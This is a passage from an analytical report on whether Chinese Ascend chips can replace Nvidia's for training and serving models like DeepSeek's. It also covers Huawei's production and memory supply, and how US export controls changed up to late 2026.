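LongCat suggests that developers can train a model on Chinese chips, though they need more of them. DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in a private session in July 2026 that it takes about four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, according to a leaked transcript. He estimated that training a model on the scale of today's largest would take around 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. Liang was also willing to pay a premium of 50%, 100% or even 200% for Huawei's systems because DeepSeek can't get enough of Nvidia's.

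Cunningham found that the ratio depends on the workload. For inference, one GB300 does the work of roughly three to five Ascend chips, so Liang's figure is reasonable. For training frontier models, it does the work of eight to ten, whether they are 910Cs or 950DTs. Training relies more on raw arithmetic, where Nvidia's lead is larger, and a big Ascend cluster also loses more time to communication and failures.

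These ratios come from a model of the hardware, for which Cunningham had to assume the utilisation and the lost time. Nobody has published a test in which the two chips trained the same large model. The Pangu run gives the training ratio some support, because if an H800 trains about three times as fast as a 910C, a ratio of eight or more for the much newer GB300 is not surprising.

The difference matters because Liang applied the four-to-one ratio to training. With Cunningham's ratio, replacing 50,000 GB300s would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend chips instead of 200,000, and a cluster that large would be harder to synchronize.

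Cunningham's estimates for a smaller project are more encouraging for Huawei. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, probably needed a little over twice LongCat's computation. He estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train such a model in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, compared with about five days for the same number of GB300s. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a model, because researchers first test designs and data on smaller versions. Cunningham therefore thinks a mostly domestic project of this size would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips for much of a year.

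### How much of training is really inference?

Training overlaps with serving more than it did when SiliconFlow launched its service. Developers now do much of their post-training, the refinement after pre-training, by reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a problem, other software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the time goes into generating answers, which is ordinary inference. It can run on separate copies of the model, so if one fails, the others can continue. DeepSeek's engineers list this work among the cases where their mixture-of-experts technique gave its largest speed-up, as much as 1.96 times.

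A chip that serves models well can therefore do a good deal of post-training. Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that these could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training.

Ascend can also do the harder job of updating a model's parameters. The Shenzhen engineers updated every parameter of V4-Pro on 910Cs, first with more pre-training on specialised text and then with worked examples. They raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22%. The model's average score on problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, which covers what appears to be the same project, reports that the cluster had at least 1,000 chips and notes that post-training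 is a much smaller job than pre-training a frontier model from scratch.

R1's post-training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, including the preparation of training examples, compared with 2.788 million for training V3. If DeepSeek had moved all of R1's post-training to Ascend, it would have saved only about 5% of the Nvidia GPU-hours needed for both models.

That percentage has probably risen since, and it understates the value of post-training. In July 2026 DeepSeek released an update of V4-Flash with the same architecture and size, improved only by further post-training. DeepSeek reports that the update substantially outperforms the earlier preview of the much larger V4-Pro on several programming and agent benchmarks. If Chinese companies can get gains like these by post-training on Ascend chips, they can save their Nvidia chips for pre-training.

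When training and inference run on different makes of chip, it is harder to make their calculations match exactly. DeepSeek's engineers try to make them agree to the last bit, so that the model generating the answers behaves exactly like the one they are adjusting. Post-training also needs a pre-trained model to start from, and the one the Shenzhen engineers improved on Ascend was probably pre-trained on Nvidia hardware.

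## Did the deployment show that US export controls were failing?

The launch showed that the controls hadn't stopped a Chinese company from serving a leading model, but SiliconFlow's service was too small to show whether China had enough chips. At the decode speed measured in the June 2025 paper, a fully loaded Ascend 910C produces about 168 million tokens a day. Fewer than 1,000 such chips could have handled SiliconFlow's average December 2025 traffic of about 163 billion tokens a day, even if all of them had been output tokens. Peaks in demand would raise that number, perhaps to a few thousand.

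SiliconFlow's spending suggests a similar scale. Its 2025 cost of revenue, 68.6 million yuan, was enough to rent about 550 H800s for the year at two dollars an hour each. Export controls are meant to limit a whole country's computing power. A start-up can find a few hundred accelerators even during a severe shortage, so a deployment of this size is weak evidence that the controls were failing.

The Hugging Face article that called domestic chips "sufficient" drew on the early DeepSeek services, but most of the argument about the controls concerns Huawei's chips in general.

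### Backfire, shortage or higher costs

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that "the export control was a failure". He argued that the controls had deprived Nvidia of much of its Chinese market and spurred Chinese rivals to develop faster, with their government's support. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument. He was milder in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony for a Senate hearing on 3 December. He wrote that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

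The state-run Global Times goes further. Its report *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) quotes the analyst Liu Dingding as saying that domestic alternatives are now fully viable. Liu adds that Nvidia must "either ease its sales restrictions on China or lower prices", although governments, not Nvidia, impose those restrictions.

Sales figures give this view some support. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts forecast that Chinese accelerators will supply 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But a high market share doesn't mean a large supply. If Nvidia sold nothing in China, Chinese companies would have nearly the whole market however few chips they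 made.

Supporters of the controls focus on how much computing power Huawei can produce in total. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and only 2% as much in 2027. On this view, good Ascend chips do little to close the gap if Huawei can't make enough of them.

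Tech Buzz China and Cunningham take a position between these two. They think the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly shape how developers design models "rather than determine whether those models can be built". Their main example is Meituan's LongCat 2.0. To make up for weaker chips, Meituan gave the model a 135-billion-parameter block that stores recurring token patterns, so the chips could look up some results instead of calculating them. It also grouped up to 48 machines into tightly linked units, which Meituan says raised training throughput by about 30%.

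Chinese operators still have to buy more chips and networking equipment and find more rack space, but electricity is no longer the main extra cost. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, and that the older 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT.

### How many Ascend chips could Huawei make?

In February 2025, the month of SiliconFlow's launch, the Financial Times reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs that year. It also reported that the yield, the share of chips that work, was close to 40%, double that of a year earlier. But Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

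Those figures don't show who made the dies. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US restrictions. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials in reporting that TSMC had since made more than two million Ascend dies for companies acting as fronts for Huawei. In their analysis of CloudMatrix384, Patel and colleagues identified the chip designer Sophgo as an intermediary that had bought about $500 million of wafers. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

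Two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if a quarter are lost in packaging, the rate Allen's industry sources gave. Either total is several times Kessler's figure for a year's production. The February 2025 service may well have run on dies made in Taiwan. If so, it was evidence that Huawei had evaded the controls, and much weaker evidence that Chinese factories could do without foreign ones. This matters for policy because officials can close a gap in enforcement more easily than they can undo an advance in Chinese manufacturing.

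Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted their export in December 2024. That would supply about 1.6 million 910Cs. If Huawei used eight million stacks with the TSMC dies, it would have enough left for some 600,000 more chips with dies made in China. After that, Huawei would need a new source of memory, even if yields improved.

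By late 2026 Huawei had found a source of high-bandwidth memory, but outsiders don't know what it is. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese memory maker yet produces this memory in volume, and that Huawei ships its own without naming a source. Memory remains expensive. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters.

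Estimates of China's AI chip capacity for 2026 differ widely. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a blog post by a data-centre contractor, puts it at the equivalent of 450,000 Nvidia H200s. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so that would match about 590,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. White House officials reportedly thought in December 2025 that Huawei alone could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. Neither estimate settles the matter, because Introl isn't a strong source and the officials' figure became public through an unnamed person.

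Huawei isn't China's only supplier. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and that a smaller rival, Iluvatar CoreX, had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. Developers can't easily combine different makes of chip in one training run, because they use different software, networks and number formats. This matters much less for inference, since each make can serve different users. SiliconFlow's business is to make such a mixture usable, so its work may have added more to China's supply of inference compute than the launch suggested.

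### What SiliconFlow's experience adds

Within weeks of the launch, Yuan Jinhui said that SiliconFlow had to limit its free users. This shows that demand exceeded the capacity the company was willing to pay for, but not that Ascend chips had run out, because every token free users consume costs money and brings in no revenue.

SiliconFlow has since told prospective investors that the supply of international chips is "not a critical bottleneck" for it. It buys no chips directly and leases both Chinese and foreign computing power from other companies. But it also lists chip controls among the risks to its business, and says that some US companies' chips perform much better and are more adaptable.

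These statements are compatible because a small company that rents computing power can switch suppliers when one type of chip is scarce, but China as a whole can't end a shortage by renting. SiliconFlow's suppliers would still have to find the chips, and SiliconFlow warns that they may not get enough at a reasonable price.

### Inference demand and DeepSeek's 160,000 chips

Reasoning models, which generate a lot of text before they answer, and agents, which call a model many times to complete a task, make inference a larger part of the demand for chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that DeepSeek's paid services alone process 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, roughly 20 to 60 times SiliconFlow's traffic in December 2025.

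They also estimate that DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators could process about 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day running mostly V4-Flash, the smaller model, which is enough to meet the estimated demand. Running only V4-Pro, they could process about 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, which may not be enough. A company short of chips can therefore steer users to a smaller model, so that they get weaker answers instead of having their requests refused.

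The growth of inference supports both sides of the argument. Serving requests on Ascend frees Nvidia chips for training, so good Chinese inference chips weaken the controls. But agents use so many tokens that a chip shortage limits how many agents a country can run, so a shortage does more harm than it did when chips were mostly used for training.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. That is ten times its earlier allocation and 80% of the most Kessler expected Huawei to make in 2025. DeepSeek has no current plan to train on the chips.

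At 250,000 yuan each, the cards would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, which is a large sum for a young company. But at the 118 yuan an hour that DeepSeek reports for each 950DT, a card kept fully busy would recover its purchase price in about 88 days, before electricity, servers and other costs.

This helps explain why Liang Wenfeng was willing to pay such high premiums for Huawei's systems when DeepSeek couldn't get enough of Nvidia's. For now, the Inner Mongolia plan is evidence of how many chips DeepSeek wants, not of an end to the scarcity, because its timing depends on how many Huawei can produce. If Huawei delivers all 160,000 on top of its other orders, the case that the controls constrain China by limiting how many chips it can get will be much weaker.

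### How US policy changed

The US government first responded to Huawei's progress by tightening export controls, then partly eased them. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which halted sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported that on 13 May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US controls. In July the government reversed course on the H20.

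BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumes that their makers broke US rules, because the chips were probably designed with American software or manufactured with equipment based on American technology. Anyone who knowingly uses such a chip without permission risks fines or prison. BIS later removed the phrase "anywhere in the world" from its press release but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

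SiliconFlow's service almost certainly ran on one of the listed chips. The guidance could do little to deter a Chinese start-up with Chinese customers, but a multinational company had more to lose by ignoring it. Complying might also cause the company trouble in China, where the commerce ministry threatened legal action against companies that followed the American guidance.

Officials cited Huawei more openly when they relaxed the controls. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defended the H20 reversal as a way to keep Huawei from taking the whole Chinese market. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). White House officials had reportedly concluded that this added little risk because Huawei's CloudMatrix384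 already performed comparably to Nvidia's systems. The R1 measurements that Huawei and SiliconFlow had published came from the same machine. They support the comparison with H100-class chips for serving R1, but they don't show how many such machines Huawei could build.

The official texts don't use this argument. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, refers to maintaining America's technological superiority, and its background section doesn't mention Huawei. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

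The H200 rule was an unusual test of the backfire argument because the US offered to sell the chips and China held back. Even before the rule took effect, Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

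In August, China let in some H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

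Beijing may have first decided that it needed its own chips because of American controls. By 2026, though, Chinese policy was also protecting Huawei's market, and lifting the American restrictions would not have given that market back to Nvidia.

The United States tightened its rules again on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A foreign data centre just below the threshold could have served most of SiliconFlow's traffic in December 2025, so the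 rule covers inference on quite a modest scale.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also makes it harder for chip factories to accept orders from designers that BIS hasn't approved. Huawei reportedly obtained its TSMC dies through such orders. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. Its announcement doesn't mention Ascend.

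At the Senate hearing two weeks later, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had done so, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written statement, Huang said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

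Smuggling weakens the controls, because every chip that gets through adds to China's supply. It also suggests that Huawei's Ascend chips haven't met Chinese demand, since buyers would have little reason to take the legal risk if they could get enough of them to do the same work.
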